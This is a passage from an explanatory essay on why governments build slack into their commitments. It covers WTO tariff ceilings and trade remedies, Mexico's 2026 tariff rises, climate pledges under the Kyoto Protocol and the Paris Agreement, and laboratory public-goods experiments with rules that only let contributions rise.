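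Exporters may respond to a ceiling even if the tariff never reaches it. A firm that must pay for distributors, product testing and advertising before it sells abroad will worry that the tariff will rise after it has spent the money. Kyle Handley found that more exporters entered the Australian market in sectors with less overhang. With Nuno Limão, he also estimated that reduced policy uncertainty accounts for 22% of the growth in China's exports to the United States after China joined the WTO in 2001. The China estimate shows the effect of a tight commitment, but it is little evidence about slack ceilings because American ceilings leave almost no slack.

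To see whether slack ceilings affect what governments do, Bacchetta and Piermartini calculated how often governments raised or lowered a tariff from one year to the next, depending on how far the tariff was below its ceiling.

| Room below the ceiling | Tariffs raised in a year | Tariffs lowered in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 1.4% | 17.5% |
| 5 to 10 points | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| 10 to 20 points | 4.6% | 16.0% |
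| 20 to 30 points | 7.4% | 14.5% |
| 30 to 40 points | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Over 40 points | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| No ceiling | 3.6% | 9.3% |

Governments rarely raised tariffs that were close to their ceilings. When the overhang exceeded 30 points, they raised tariffs almost as often as they lowered them, and the authors conclude that the ceilings' restraining effect is largely lost at that level. Some of the cuts in the top rows were required because many members were still phasing in their Uruguay Round commitments.

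Governments raised 4.1% of tariffs that had a ceiling and 3.6% of those that had none (bottom row), so the raw figures don't suggest that ceilings restrain tariffs. But when Bacchetta and Piermartini controlled for economic growth, industry size and other influences, they found that tariffs with a ceiling were much less likely to rise. To keep unbound tariffs in the calculation, they had to assign them a notional overhang. They chose 80 points, so the size of the effect depends partly on an arbitrary number.

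Groppo and Piermartini (2014), in *Trade Policy Uncertainty and the WTO*, avoided this problem by studying only tariffs with ceilings. They reconstructed each ceiling year by year from 1996 to 2011 because many ceilings came down in stages. Brazil's ceiling on one type of tuna, for example, fell from 55% to 35% in five equal steps. They estimated how likely a government was to raise a tariff, based on the room below the ceiling, recent jumps in imports, the country's market power and other factors. They found that an increase was more likely when there was more room below the ceiling.

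To estimate what the WTO contributes, they replaced each ceiling with the prohibitive tariff, the rate at which imports would stop. For example, a product with a 10% tariff and an import demand elasticity of 2 would have a prohibitive tariff of 65%. With that much room to raise tariffs, the model predicts that the chance of an increase would be 9.5 percentage points higher, or about 490 more increases per country each year, compared with an actual average of 166. Two other ways of measuring room gave 11.4 and 16.4 points.

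Governments might have asked for high ceilings on the products whose tariffs they expected to raise, in which case the slack would reflect later increases and not cause them. Groppo and Piermartini checked this with twelve countries that joined the WTO in 2000 or later, predicting their ceilings from their tariffs and imports before they joined. The effect of the ceiling was larger than in the ordinary estimate for the same countries. This eases the concern, although a country's old tariffs may also reflect the political pressures that drive later increases.

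The 9.5-point estimate still needs caution because it describes a world in which WTO members have no effective ceilings, and no such world exists in the data. Unbound tariffs are the nearest real equivalent, and Groppo and Piermartini found that governments raised these less often than bound tariffs with more than 5 points of slack. They call this a paradox and leave it for later research, but mention that governments may negotiate ceilings where tariffs are most likely to change.

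*How WTO Commitments Tame Uncertainty* (Jakubik and Piermartini, 2019) examines how governments respond when imports of a product jump. Its model, which covers 129 WTO members, predicts that a tariff increase would be about 4.5 times as likely if governments could raise tariffs to the prohibitive rate. The share of world trade subject to such increases would rise from about 1% to 10.5%. The estimate extrapolates a long way, since the average room for an increase would grow from 23 to 159 percentage points.

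Roberta Piermartini of the WTO's research staff co-wrote all three of these papers, and they share much of their data, so they are not three independent confirmations. Together they make a good case that governments raise tariffs less often when they have less room to do so. It is much less clear from them whether a ceiling 40 points above the tariff changes a government's behaviour at all.

### Raising the tariff or opening an investigation

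Governments do use the slack. Groppo and Piermartini report that Argentina raised more than half of its tariffs between 2003 and 2004. They also found that governments were more likely to raise tariffs when economic growth was weak, as we would expect if they keep the slack as insurance, and less likely to do so in the year after the WTO reviewed their trade policy.

A government that wants to protect an industry may also be able to use trade remedies, which are extra duties that WTO rules allow even when they take a tariff above its ceiling. Anti-dumping duties apply to imports sold below their normal value, countervailing duties offset foreign subsidies, and safeguards respond to surges in imports. Unlike a tariff increase within the ceiling, each remedy requires an investigation and evidence that domestic producers have suffered or face injury, and other members can challenge the result.

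Jakubik and Piermartini suggest that a government with plenty of slack may still open an anti-dumping investigation because doing so helps its reputation. An unexplained tariff increase may make partners doubt its commitment to open trade, whereas an anti-dumping duty comes with a stated reason and a time limit. In their model, a government ignores a small jump in imports. It may choose an anti-dumping duty for a somewhat larger one, because partners would see a general tariff increase as unjustified. When the jump is big enough to excuse a general increase, the government uses the slack to raise its tariff. It returns to anti-dumping when the duty it wants would exceed the ceiling.

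*Law, politics, and the true cost of protectionism* (Pelc and Busch, 2013) studied 22 emerging economies that could use either trade remedies or the slack in their tariff bindings. Governments used trade remedies for mid-sized import surges, which were large enough for them to prove injury but not so large that they had little incentive to prove it. They preferred to use the slack for smaller surges and for larger ones, where the injury was presumably obvious without formal proof.

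Trade remedies are more common where governments have little or no overhang left. Kuenzel's *WTO Tariff Commitments and Temporary Protection* examined 30 WTO members between 1996 and 2014. Products with no overhang were nearly five times as likely to face a new trade-remedy investigation in the following year as products with more than 40 points of overhang. Lower overhang was still associated with more investigations after accounting for retaliation, the business cycle, lobbying and import competition.

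If governments replaced one kind of protection with another, tight ceilings would achieve little. Pelc observes in a book chapter that countries use escape provisions more often after making more ambitious commitments, which lends some support to the idea that the total amount of protection stays constant.

The frequencies that Jakubik and Piermartini report suggest that anti-dumping actions fall far short of replacing the tariff increases that ceilings prevent. When imports jumped and a government had room below the ceiling, it raised the tariff 4.3% of the time and began an anti-dumping action 0.11% of the time. When it had no room, the anti-dumping figure rose only to 0.27%. These frequencies do not measure how much protection each method provides, since a single anti-dumping duty can be much steeper than an ordinary tariff increase. But the duties would have to be extraordinarily steep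 to make up the difference.

### Mexico's tariff increases of 2026

Mexico bound only a small part of its tariff cuts in the Uruguay Round, and it has since used the slack this left. On 1 January 2026 it raised tariffs on more than 1,400 product lines from countries with which it has no trade agreement, including China, India and South Korea. Most of the new rates are no higher than 35%, but the tariff on cars rose from 20% to 50%.

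Mexico's ceilings average about 36%. The usual ceiling for manufactured goods is 35%, and the ceiling for cars is 50%. When the government proposed the increases in September 2025, Marcelo Ebrard, the economy minister, said it would raise the tariff on cars to the highest level permitted. The main rates therefore reach the ceilings without exceeding them, though only a comparison of every product could rule out breaches on individual products.

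Mexico could do this on its own authority, whereas the EU had to renegotiate its ceilings to raise its steel tariffs.

The episode only partly fits the insurance model. Mexican manufacturers wanted relief from Chinese competition, as the model describes, but the United States was also pressing Mexico to keep Chinese goods out. The ceiling, negotiated in the early 1990s, happened to leave room to respond to that pressure too. For exporters in China and South Korea, it capped the tariff on cars at 50%, though that may be little help to a Korean manufacturer that had planned around a 20% tariff.

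### Escape clauses and tighter ceilings

If governments keep slack as insurance, a reliable escape clause should allow them to accept lower ceilings. Beshkar and Bond made this argument in a later model, which Kuenzel summarises. In the model, a government can prove, at some cost, that it is under unusual pressure. If that cost is low enough, the best agreement has no overhang, and the government uses the escape clause when it needs protection. Slack is the better insurance when the cost is high.

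In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested a similar idea using anti-dumping duties, the most heavily used trade remedy. WTO rules let every member impose these duties, but a government first needs a domestic law and procedure for doing so. Kucik and Reinhardt asked whether countries with these in place made deeper commitments.

Simply comparing countries with and without anti-dumping laws would mislead. A government that intends to accept low ceilings has a reason to pass an anti-dumping law first, so the commitment might cause the law. Countries also choose whether to join the WTO, and only members have WTO ceilings to compare. If the countries most eager for open trade are more likely both to join and to pass anti-dumping laws, the laws may appear to lower tariffs even if they have no effect.

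Kucik and Reinhardt therefore modelled these choices instead of treating them as given. They found that joining the WTO did make countries more likely to adopt an anti-dumping mechanism. Even after they corrected for this, countries with a mechanism were significantly more likely to join, agree to tighter ceilings and charge lower tariffs. The correction depends on assumptions about why governments adopt such laws, so the finding is less secure than an experimental one would be.

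If an escape clause merely replaced slack, it would lower the ceiling but not the tariffs governments charge. That the tariffs charged are also lower suggests that some governments open their markets further when they know they can close them again in an emergency. However, a study by Michael Moore and Maurizio Zanardi, which Kuenzel cites, found no evidence that developing countries liberalised more after using anti-dumping duties. The two findings are compatible if governments value having an escape clause more than they gain from using it.

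Anti-dumping is also an odd form of insurance, because a government can use it only when foreign firms sell below normal value, which may not be when its own industry is in trouble, and can aim the duty at particular exporters. Bond notes that governments have turned to it partly because its requirements are less rigorous than those for safeguards. An escape provision that is too easy to use would undo the benefit of a tight ceiling, but Bond thinks the weakening of the WTO's escape provisions has made it harder for the major trading countries to keep cooperating.

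## Climate pledges with padded baselines, conditions and easy targets

A government that exceeds its tariff ceiling can expect its trading partners to retaliate. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, governments are also expected to strengthen their commitments and not weaken them, but the agreement provides for no retaliation when a government misses its target. If governments promised less than they intended only because retreat had serious consequences, their climate pledges should contain little slack. Some pledges contain a great deal, while others go far beyond what governments are doing.

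### A one-way rule without a penalty

Every country in the Paris Agreement submits a national pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. Under Article 4.3, each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the current one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Article 4.11 allows a government to adjust its pledge at any time to make it more ambitious. Neither article mentions lowering a pledge, and lawyers disagree about whether the agreement forbids it.

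Governments must report their progress, but the agreement does not oblige them to reach the target, and its compliance committee cannot impose sanctions. Pressure to reach it has to come from voters, campaigners, other governments and sometimes national courts. Tørstad and Wiborg cite the Urgenda case of 2019, in which the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions to 25% below their 1990 level by 2020.

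Progression from one pledge to the next is easier to check than ambition. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj says in Imperial College London's *COP30* that there is "currently no clear way" to measure whether a pledge is as ambitious as the agreement expects. A government can therefore satisfy the progression rule by making each pledge slightly stronger than the last, which is easier if its first pledge was weak.

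### Surplus allowances under the Kyoto Protocol

Climate commitments contained slack before the Paris rule. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on emissions from industrialised countries for 2008–12. Each country received an allowance for every tonne it was permitted to emit, and could sell any it did not need.

Russia and Ukraine agreed to keep their emissions at the 1990 level. By 1997 the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut Russia's emissions by about a third and Ukraine's by about half. Neither country came close to using its full allowance, and critics called the surplus "hot air". At the end of 2012 Russia had more than 5 billion tonnes of surplus allowances and Ukraine had about 2.5 billion.

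In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) calculated that the participating countries together emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than they were allowed. They attributed 2.2 billion of this to hot air, so almost all the apparent success came from where negotiators had set the limits.

Russia and Ukraine could argue that they needed room for their economies to recover, which is the insurance motive. But the allowances were also worth money, so both governments had reason to want a generous limit even if they were certain they would never need it.

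Other governments tried to remove the slack in 2012, when they negotiated limits for 2013–20. The new rules cancelled any allowances above a country's average emissions in 2008–10. Ukraine objected, and Russia declined to take a new limit. Ukraine used the 1990 baseline again in its first Paris pledge, promising to keep its 2030 emissions below 60% of the 1990 level, although they had been about 43% of that level in 2012.

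### Turkey's projected emissions

A historical baseline is a matter of record, but many governments instead promise a cut from business as usual, their own projection of emissions without new climate policies. Tørstad and Wiborg report that 78 of the first Paris pledges took this form, compared with 32 that set an absolute limit on emissions, 9 that set a target relative to economic output and 35 that only described policies.

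Turkey's pledge of September 2015 shows how much a pledge can depend on the projection of business-as-usual emissions. The government promised to cut emissions by "up to 21 percent" from that projection by 2030. The table shows the calculation in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that combines all greenhouse gases, weighted by how much they warm the planet.

| | Million tonnes |
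|---|---|
| Turkey's emissions in 2012 | 440 |
| Business-as-usual projection for 2030 | 1,175 |
| Promised cut of 21% | 246 |
| Pledged level for 2030 | 929 |
| Turkey's emissions in 2022 | 558 |

Turkey's promised cut would have let its emissions more than double. Emissions would have had to grow by about 5.6% a year from 2012 to reach the business-as-usual figure, but they had grown by only about 3.9% a year since 1990. Even the pledged level of 929 million tonnes allowed growth of 4.2% a year, so Turkey could have kept its promise while its emissions rose faster than before.

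Emissions actually grew by about 2.4% a year between 2012 and 2022. They would have to grow by 6.6% a year for the rest of the decade to reach the limit in the original pledge. The true gap is a little larger than the table shows, because the pledge counts the carbon that forests absorb and the figures for actual emissions leave it out.

Not all of this gap was deliberate. The Turkish economy had grown quickly before 2015, and the government may have believed its forecast. A currency crisis in 2018 and the pandemic then held emissions down. But anyone who compared the projection with the past growth rate when Turkey made the pledge could already see that the target would require little effort.

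In 2023 Turkey raised its promised cut from 21% to 41% of the same projection, which lowered the permitted level of emissions in 2030 to 695 million tonnes. The government could say that it had nearly doubled its promise, and the new pledge clearly met the Paris requirement of progression, but it still allowed emissions to rise by a quarter from their 2022 level. Similarly, a country can lower a high tariff ceiling and still have room to raise the tariff it actually charges.

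A government can also weaken a pledge without changing its headline percentage by revising the baseline. In 2020 Brazil repeated its promise to cut emissions by 43% from their 2005 level by 2030, but it had revised its estimate of the 2005 level upward. The same percentage therefore allowed roughly 400 million tonnes more emissions in 2030. Brazil returned to its original level of ambition in 2023, after a change of government.

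### Promises that depend on other people's money

Many developing countries include two targets in one pledge, one to meet on their own and a higher one that depends on international support. Indonesia's 2022 pledge, for example, is to cut emissions to 31.89% below business as usual without support and 43.2% below with it. Pauw and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*, counted 136 national pledges that depended at least partly on conditions such as finance or technology transfer.

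The lower figure is the bound level. If the money does not arrive, the government can miss the higher figure without breaking its promise, so the condition works as an escape clause.

Conditional pledges can still be made in good faith. Rich countries agreed in Paris to support poorer ones, and Article 4.5 recognises that this support will allow developing countries to be more ambitious. A poor country that states what it could do with help is asking for the support it was promised. In a 2020 survey cited by Tørstad and Wiborg, government representatives named a lack of money and administrative capacity as the two main obstacles to stronger pledges.

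A condition is more credible as a genuine claim for finance when the government says how much money it needs and what the money would buy. Many conditional pledges leave this vague, so nobody can establish whether the condition was met, and the government can always say that support fell short.

In 2022, India pledged that non-fossil sources would make up half of its electricity capacity by 2030, with the help of technology transfer and cheap international finance. It reached that share in July 2025, according to *2035 NDC* by Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project that assesses governments' climate policies. India may have received some of the support it asked for, but it did not need five more years of it, so the condition protected the government against a risk that turned out to be small.

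Rich countries have used conditions too. Around the time of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the European Union promised to cut emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. The condition was meant to draw out promises from those countries. The EU never decided that they had made comparable efforts, so it kept the 20% target. Its emissions nonetheless fell by about 31% by 2020. The pandemic explains part of the fall, but emissions were already 24% below the 1990 level in 2019.

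Conditions matter a lot to individual countries but less to the world total. According to the summary of the latest UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), fully implementing the new pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% from 2025 levels by 2035. In earlier editions, the ends of such ranges represented the unconditional and conditional pledges. If they still do, meeting the conditions would cut emissions by about another 2.3 billion tonnes a year. Even then, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the lowest path that UNEP still considers possible for returning warming to 1.5°C this century.

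### Targets already within reach in China and India

China and India rely less on projections of what would have happened without new policies. They set targets for clean energy, forests or emissions per unit of economic output. The table compares five of these targets with what existing policies would deliver anyway. The later figures come mainly from Climate Action Tracker's *China* (2025) and its other assessments of the two countries. A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the capacity of one large power station.

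| Target | Outlook when announced | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| China: 1,200 GW of wind and solar by 2030 | About 535 GW installed at the end of 2020, with 120 GW added that year | Passed in 2024 |
| China: 3,600 GW of wind and solar by 2035 | 1,673 GW installed by June 2025 | 1,840 GW at the end of 2025; up to 4,277 GW projected for 2030 |
| China: emissions 7–10% below their peak by 2035 | 10–16% fall projected | 5% to about 23% fall projected |
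| India: 50% non-fossil capacity by 2030 | Current action expected to exceed it | Reached in July 2025 |
| India: 60% non-fossil capacity by 2035 | Expected by 2030 or earlier | Over 60% projected for 2030 and about 70% for 2035 |

Wind and solar targets are the clearest cases of under-pledging. When President Xi Jinping announced China's 1,200 GW goal in December 2020, the country needed to add about 67 GW a year to reach it. It added 120 GW in 2020. That year was unusual because developers rushed to finish wind farms before a subsidy ended, but the goal still required much less than the industry had shown it could build.

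China then set its next goal, 3,600 GW by 2035, in the same way. To reach it, China needs to add 176 GW a year from the end of 2025, about two fifths of the 430 GW it added in 2025. The government already knew how far it had exceeded its previous goal, so a surprise fall in the price of solar panels cannot explain why the new goal is so low.

China's emissions target is a less certain case. In November 2025 Climate Action Tracker expected existing policies to cut emissions by 10–16% over the following decade, enough to meet the target. A month later the project's *2035 NDC* (2025) gave a wider range of 4–24%. By late 2026, after adding newer emissions data and China's goal for renewable energy consumption, Climate Action Tracker's *China* projected a fall of only 5% from the peak in its conservative scenario, which would miss the target, and about 23% in its optimistic scenario.

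If every outcome between 5% and 23% were equally likely, which the project does not claim, China would miss a 7% target about one time in nine and a 10% target slightly more than one time in four. In the model described earlier, a party with a high cost of retreat would set its pledge there. The comparison is rough because the target also counts carbon absorbed by forests and the projections do not.

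China promises to cut emissions by 7–10% while "striving to do better", so Climate Action Tracker reads the target as a floor. It adds that Chinese policymakers typically understate climate targets to make sure they can deliver them, because they value credibility more than a high headline figure. This explanation closely matches the motive for under-pledging, though it comes from outside analysts rather than the officials who set the target.

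### Where China promised too much

The same government also took on a target it may miss. In 2021 it promised to cut carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, by more than 65% from the 2005 level by 2030, up from an earlier promise of 60–65%. It also aimed to cut intensity by 18% between 2020 and 2025, but had achieved only 12% by the end of 2024. Climate Action Tracker blames the shortfall partly on the pandemic and slower economic growth.

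In late 2025 the project calculated that China's total emissions would have to fall to 14.4 billion tonnes in 2030 to meet the intensity target, but it projected emissions of 14.6 to 15.3 billion. The newer projections range from 13.4 to 15.2 billion, so the target may be achievable.

China has also changed how it measures intensity. The new method adds falling emissions from processes such as cement making and leaves out the fast-growing use of fossil fuels as raw materials in the chemical industry. Climate Action Tracker concludes that the change weakens the target. By redefining its measure, a government can weaken a target without announcing a lower number, much as Brazil did when it revised its baseline.

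China retreated more openly on coal. It had promised to "strictly control" the growth of coal use and new coal power plants, and then to reduce coal use gradually in 2026–30. *China's Climate Transition* (2025), from CREA, a research centre that studies energy and air pollution, judged that China would break the first promise and noted that its new pledge omits the second. The Paris rule of progression did not prevent this, because China could drop one part of its pledge and still present a pledge that was stronger overall.

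### India's targets and its rising emissions

India has repeatedly reached its capacity targets early. In 2015 it promised that non-fossil sources would make up 40% of its capacity by 2030, and in 2021 it announced that they already did. Climate Action Tracker judged that the stronger targets of 2022 were an improvement only on paper, because India would exceed them with the action it was already taking. In March 2026 the government announced a target of 60% by 2035, which Climate Action Tracker expected India to meet by 2030 or sooner (*India already on track to meet new 2035 target*).

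Asia News Network's *India updates climate targets as energy crisis bites* quotes an analyst who thinks India's government could have aimed higher but prefers to deliver what it commits to instead of "playing catch-up later". This is similar to the explanation given for China, and it is also an outsider's view.

A capacity target is also easier to meet than a target for electricity generated, because solar panels and wind turbines spend many hours producing little or nothing. Non-fossil sources can make up half of India's capacity while supplying only about a quarter of its electricity. Climate Action Tracker has raised its projection of India's 2030 emissions with each assessment, so India's overhang on capacity does not mean that its emissions are lower than expected.

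India's other main target shows how much emissions can grow under an intensity target. The country promised to cut emissions per unit of output by 45% from the 2005 level by 2030, and now promises 47% by 2035. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, analysts expect the economy to grow by an average of 6.1% a year until 2035. At that rate, output would be 34% higher in 2035 than in 2030. If India only just met both targets, its emissions could rise by about 30% over those five years.

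India's targets are easy to meet and count as under-pledges because they promise less than its policies already deliver. Here too, that slack is separate from low ambition. The targets also let emissions grow, but that does not make them under-pledges, since the Paris Agreement does not yet require developing countries to promise absolute cuts, and a poor country may fairly expect its emissions to rise.

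### Does uncertainty make governments cautious?

These cases don't show whether governments in general pledge less because they fear failing. Tørstad and Wiborg tested this across 148 countries. Nobody can observe how uncertain a government was when it wrote its pledge, so they measured how ambiguous the pledge was. They scored 20 features, such as which gases it covers and whether it depends on finance, and combined the scores in three ways. Syria, Bahrain and Bolivia had some of the most ambiguous pledges, and Norway, Canada and Japan had some of the most precise.

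They measured ambition with estimates by Yann Robiou du Pont and Malte Meinshausen of how much the world would warm if every country were as ambitious as the one in question. The estimates run from 1.2°C to more than 5.1°C. They compare each pledge with the country's fair share of the effort, which depends on its wealth, its past emissions and its emissions per person. When these criteria give different shares, the estimate uses the one most lenient to the country.

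The link between ambiguity and lower ambition was weak. All six main estimates pointed in that direction, but only one was statistically significant at the 5% level. It lost significance when the researchers used a statistical procedure to choose the control variables.

The difference between democracies and autocracies was clearer. In the most democratic countries, greater ambiguity went with lower ambition, while in the least democratic it went with slightly higher ambition. This held for all three ways of combining the scores.

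The survey experiment by Tørstad and Wiborg suggests that voters weigh delivery heavily. In it, 766 people chose between hypothetical climate agreements. Raising an agreement's chance of success from 20% to 50% made people 25 percentage points more likely to choose it, while doubling its emissions cut from 20% to 40% added only 6 points. The first change multiplies the expected cut by 2.5 and the second by 2, a difference too small to explain an effect four times as large. The sample was not representative, and people choosing between hypothetical agreements may not punish a real government in the same way.

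The comparison of countries cannot establish that uncertainty caused the caution. The researchers controlled for income from fossil fuels, vulnerability to climate change and national wealth, but acknowledge that there may be other influences they did not account for. They also could not distinguish governments that did not know what they could achieve from those that were deliberately vague.

Their measure of ambition also makes under-pledging harder to study, because it compares a pledge with a fair share rather than with what the government expected to do.

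### Governments that promise more than they deliver

Globally, policies fall short of pledges. According to UNEP figures in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026), the planet would warm by 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and by 2.6°C if governments kept their pledges. The pledges are also too weak. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that fully implementing them would cut emissions by 5–8% from the 2025 level by 2030, while the lowest remaining path back to 1.5°C requires an 18% cut.

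Estimates of global warming can hide easy targets. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates warming of 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. Where a country's target is weaker than its policies, the second estimate uses the policies. This is sensible for predicting warming, but it means that the gap between the two estimates reflects only the countries whose targets are stricter than their policies.

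The G20 group of large economies will miss its combined targets for 2030 by about 2 billion tonnes, according to GreentechLead's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, which summarises UNEP's previous report. Without the members that do better than they promised, the shortfall is as much as 4 billion tonnes. Those members therefore account for up to 2 billion tonnes of overhang. Beyond Coal's *UN Emissions Gap Report 2025* adds that seven members were likely to meet their targets with existing policies, while nine were off track or uncertain.

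The United States has the largest gap between promise and policy. In December 2024, a month before he left office, President Joe Biden pledged to cut emissions by 61–66% from their 2005 level by 2035. His successor withdrew the country from the Paris Agreement. GreentechLead reports that UNEP raised its projections of American emissions by about 1 billion tonnes after the new administration reversed climate policies. Elections may make politicians careful about promises they will have to answer for, but Biden's government could take credit for an ambitious pledge knowing that later governments would have to keep it.

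Canada has over-pledged twice. It promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut emissions by 6% from the 1990 level. Emissions rose instead, and in 2011 it announced that it would leave the treaty. Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was a deduction from the country's next allowance, which Canada avoided by withdrawing. Its Paris pledge is to cut emissions by 40–45% from the 2005 level by 2030, and by 2023 it had cut them by about 8.5%. Climate Action Tracker lists Canada with the United States and New Zealand among the countries now reversing their climate policies.

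Statistical forecasts also suggest that over-pledging is common. Tørstad and Wiborg cite work by Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery, who estimated that the median of 122 countries had a 35% chance of meeting its Paris pledge. In the simple model of pledging, a party that expects a 65% chance of falling short has a cost of retreat of about 1.5, below the 2 at which it would promise exactly what it expects to do. But the forecasts extrapolate from past trends, and governments may have expected to break with those trends.

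In *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) asked 829 climate negotiators and scientists which pledges they believed. The experts considered many of the boldest pledges, especially Europe's, to be among the most credible, though the United States was an exception. The researchers attribute much of the difference between countries to the quality of political institutions. A government that can make policies last can promise more and still be believed, which complicates the idea that a cautious government must pledge little.

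Tørstad and Wiborg cite the same survey as evidence of a trade-off between ambition and compliance. Both readings can be right, because strong institutions may help a country make and keep large promises, while any given country still finds a larger promise harder to keep.

The clearest under-pledgers are therefore Turkey, India on its capacity targets, China on wind, solar and forests, and Russia and Ukraine under Kyoto. The United States and Canada have over-pledged, and China may have done so on carbon intensity. A government can under-pledge on one target and over-pledge on another, depending on how well it can control or forecast each outcome.

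### Why the one-way rule is hard to blame

None of these countries clearly held back because it feared a higher pledge would become a permanent minimum. Russia and Ukraine accepted their generous limits eighteen years before the Paris rule existed. Turkey spent years seeking access to climate finance and ratified the Paris Agreement only in 2021, so it had reason not to promise much without getting finance in return.

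China, too, pledged cautiously before any agreement required each pledge to exceed the last. In 2009, it promised to cut carbon intensity by 40–45% by 2020, and the government reported that it had passed the upper figure in 2017. China's climate targets follow its five-year plans, so the caution may come from how officials set domestic targets and not from the treaty.

The comments on China and India also describe a fear of missing the current target. That fear would exist without a one-way rule, since missing a target can embarrass a government even if it is allowed to promise less next time. To show that the rule itself matters, researchers would need evidence that a government was confident of meeting a higher target but rejected it because future pledges would have to be higher still.

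Luck explains some of the overhang. UNEP notes that wind and solar deployment has continually outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015. A government that pledged what it expected to achieve then could have beaten its target by a wide margin. This explanation is weaker for the latest Chinese and Indian goals, which are less ambitious than projections available when the governments set them.

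Governments can also be cautious in ways that the numbers in their pledges don't show. According to a comment listed in *The pulling power of Paris*, on the website of the Norwegian research institute NUPI, governments that submitted their latest pledges late were often trying to make them more credible. Some may have lowered their targets after checking what they could deliver, and others may have found that they could promise more, but readers can't tell which from the published pledges.

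Almost every country came under the Paris rule at the same time, so there is no comparable group of countries that could lower their pledges freely. Earlier climate agreements differed from Paris in too many other ways to serve as a comparison, which is one reason researchers have tested the rule in the laboratory.

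## Experiments in which contributions may only rise

Researchers usually test one-way rules in the laboratory with a public goods game. In a simple version, four players each receive 100 units of play money, which the experimenters later convert into cash. Each player decides how many units to keep and how many to put into a common fund, without knowing the others' choices. Every unit in the fund pays half a unit to each of the four players, including any who contributed nothing.

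A contributed unit therefore earns the group 2 units but returns only half a unit to the player who gave it up. If all four players contribute everything, they double their money. Yet each would earn more by contributing nothing and collecting a share of what the others put in. Economists call this free-riding. Governments face a similar temptation over emissions, since every country benefits when another cuts.

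Real players are more generous than this reasoning suggests, at least at first. They typically begin with moderate contributions and give less as the rounds go by. Many will contribute as long as the others do, and cut back when they find they have given more than the rest.

### Three rules for one game

Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, had 340 people at the University of Magdeburg play a version of this game in groups of four. A game lasted five periods, and each player received 100 units in every period. Each group played under one of three rules:

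- Free choice: players could contribute any amount in any period.
- Never lower: players had to contribute at least as much as in the period before.
- Always higher: players had to contribute more than in the period before, until they reached 100.

After each period, players saw what every member of their group had contributed. Each group played five games in a row, and the minimum was reset to zero at the start of each game. The experimenters paid out the earnings from one game, chosen at random. Participants earned an average of 9.50 euros for about an hour.

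In each period, a player who contributed *g* units received

4.4 × (100 − *g*) − 0.02 × (100 − *g*)² + *G* − 100,

where *G* is the whole group's contribution. The first two terms give the value of the money the player keeps, and each further unit kept is worth a little less than the one before. A player who keeps 85 units would gain only 1 from keeping another, which is also what the fund pays per unit contributed. A selfish player therefore contributes 15. But the fund pays that 1 to all four players, so the group as a whole does best if everyone contributes 90. The 100 at the end is a fixed charge that does not affect anyone's choice. Over five periods, a player earns 947.5 if everyone contributes 15 and 1,510 if everyone contributes 90.

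Standard theory predicts that the rule will make no difference to total contributions. Under free choice, selfish players would each contribute 15 in all five periods, for a total of 75, and the never-lower rule allows this too. Under the always-higher rule they would each contribute 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17, which also adds up to 75.

The results were quite different. The percentages in the table measure cooperation on a scale from 0%, where everyone contributes 15, the self-interested amount, to 100%, where everyone contributes 90.

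| Rule | First period | Last period | Average | Group total per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 49.4% | 28.7% | 39.8% | 897 units |
| Never lower | 11.3% | 32.3% | 22.3% | 635 units |
| Always higher | 10.1% | 30.3% | 20.3% | 604 units |

Players initially contributed about 52 units under free choice and about 23 under either of the one-way rules (p < 0.001). Contributions then rose under the one-way rules and fell under free choice, but the rise came too late to make up for the low start. Average cooperation was significantly lower under both the never-lower rule (p = 0.003) and the always-higher rule (p = 0.001) than under free choice.

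The two one-way rules did not differ significantly from each other, either in the first period (p = 0.36) or on average (p = 0.56). Forbidding players to lower their contributions seems to have caused the harm, and forcing players to raise them added little to it.

Players held back from the start under the one-way rules. In the opening period of the first game, after only two practice periods, cooperation was 57% under free choice and about 22% under the one-way rules. Players grew more cautious with experience, and by the fifth game the opening rate had fallen to 46% under free choice, 8% under the never-lower rule and 2% under the always-higher rule.

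### The fear of being stuck while others free-ride

Gallier and Sturm think players held back because they feared committing themselves to a high contribution while the others free-rode. By the payoff formula, a player who makes that mistake loses more under the never-lower rule than under free choice. Suppose she opens with 90 and the other three contribute 15 throughout. She earns 77 in the first period, compared with 189.5 if she had also contributed 15. Under free choice she can drop to 15 in the second period and finish the game with 835, but under the never-lower rule she must keep contributing 90 and finishes with 385.

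A rule that contributions may only rise also prevents players from retaliating against free-riders by cutting their own contributions. This makes free-riding less risky than it is when players can choose freely.

To test this explanation, the researchers measured how players who had contributed more than the rest of their group in one game behaved in the next. After adjusting for how much each player had contributed before, these players cooperated 7.3 percentage points less than the others under the never-lower rule and 9.0 points less under the always-higher rule. Under free choice, the difference was 0.7 points and not statistically significant. The effect was strongest after the first game and faded later.

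This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Under free choice, a player who feels cheated can cut back within the same game, and so may react less in the next one. The researchers also didn't ask players what they expected the others to do.

The motive differs from the insurance that governments seek when they set high tariff ceilings. Players always knew they would have 100 units to spend, so they did not need to protect themselves against a shock to their own budget, but they were uncertain about one another. The simple model of pledging described earlier leaves out this uncertainty.

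### A minimum that binds everyone

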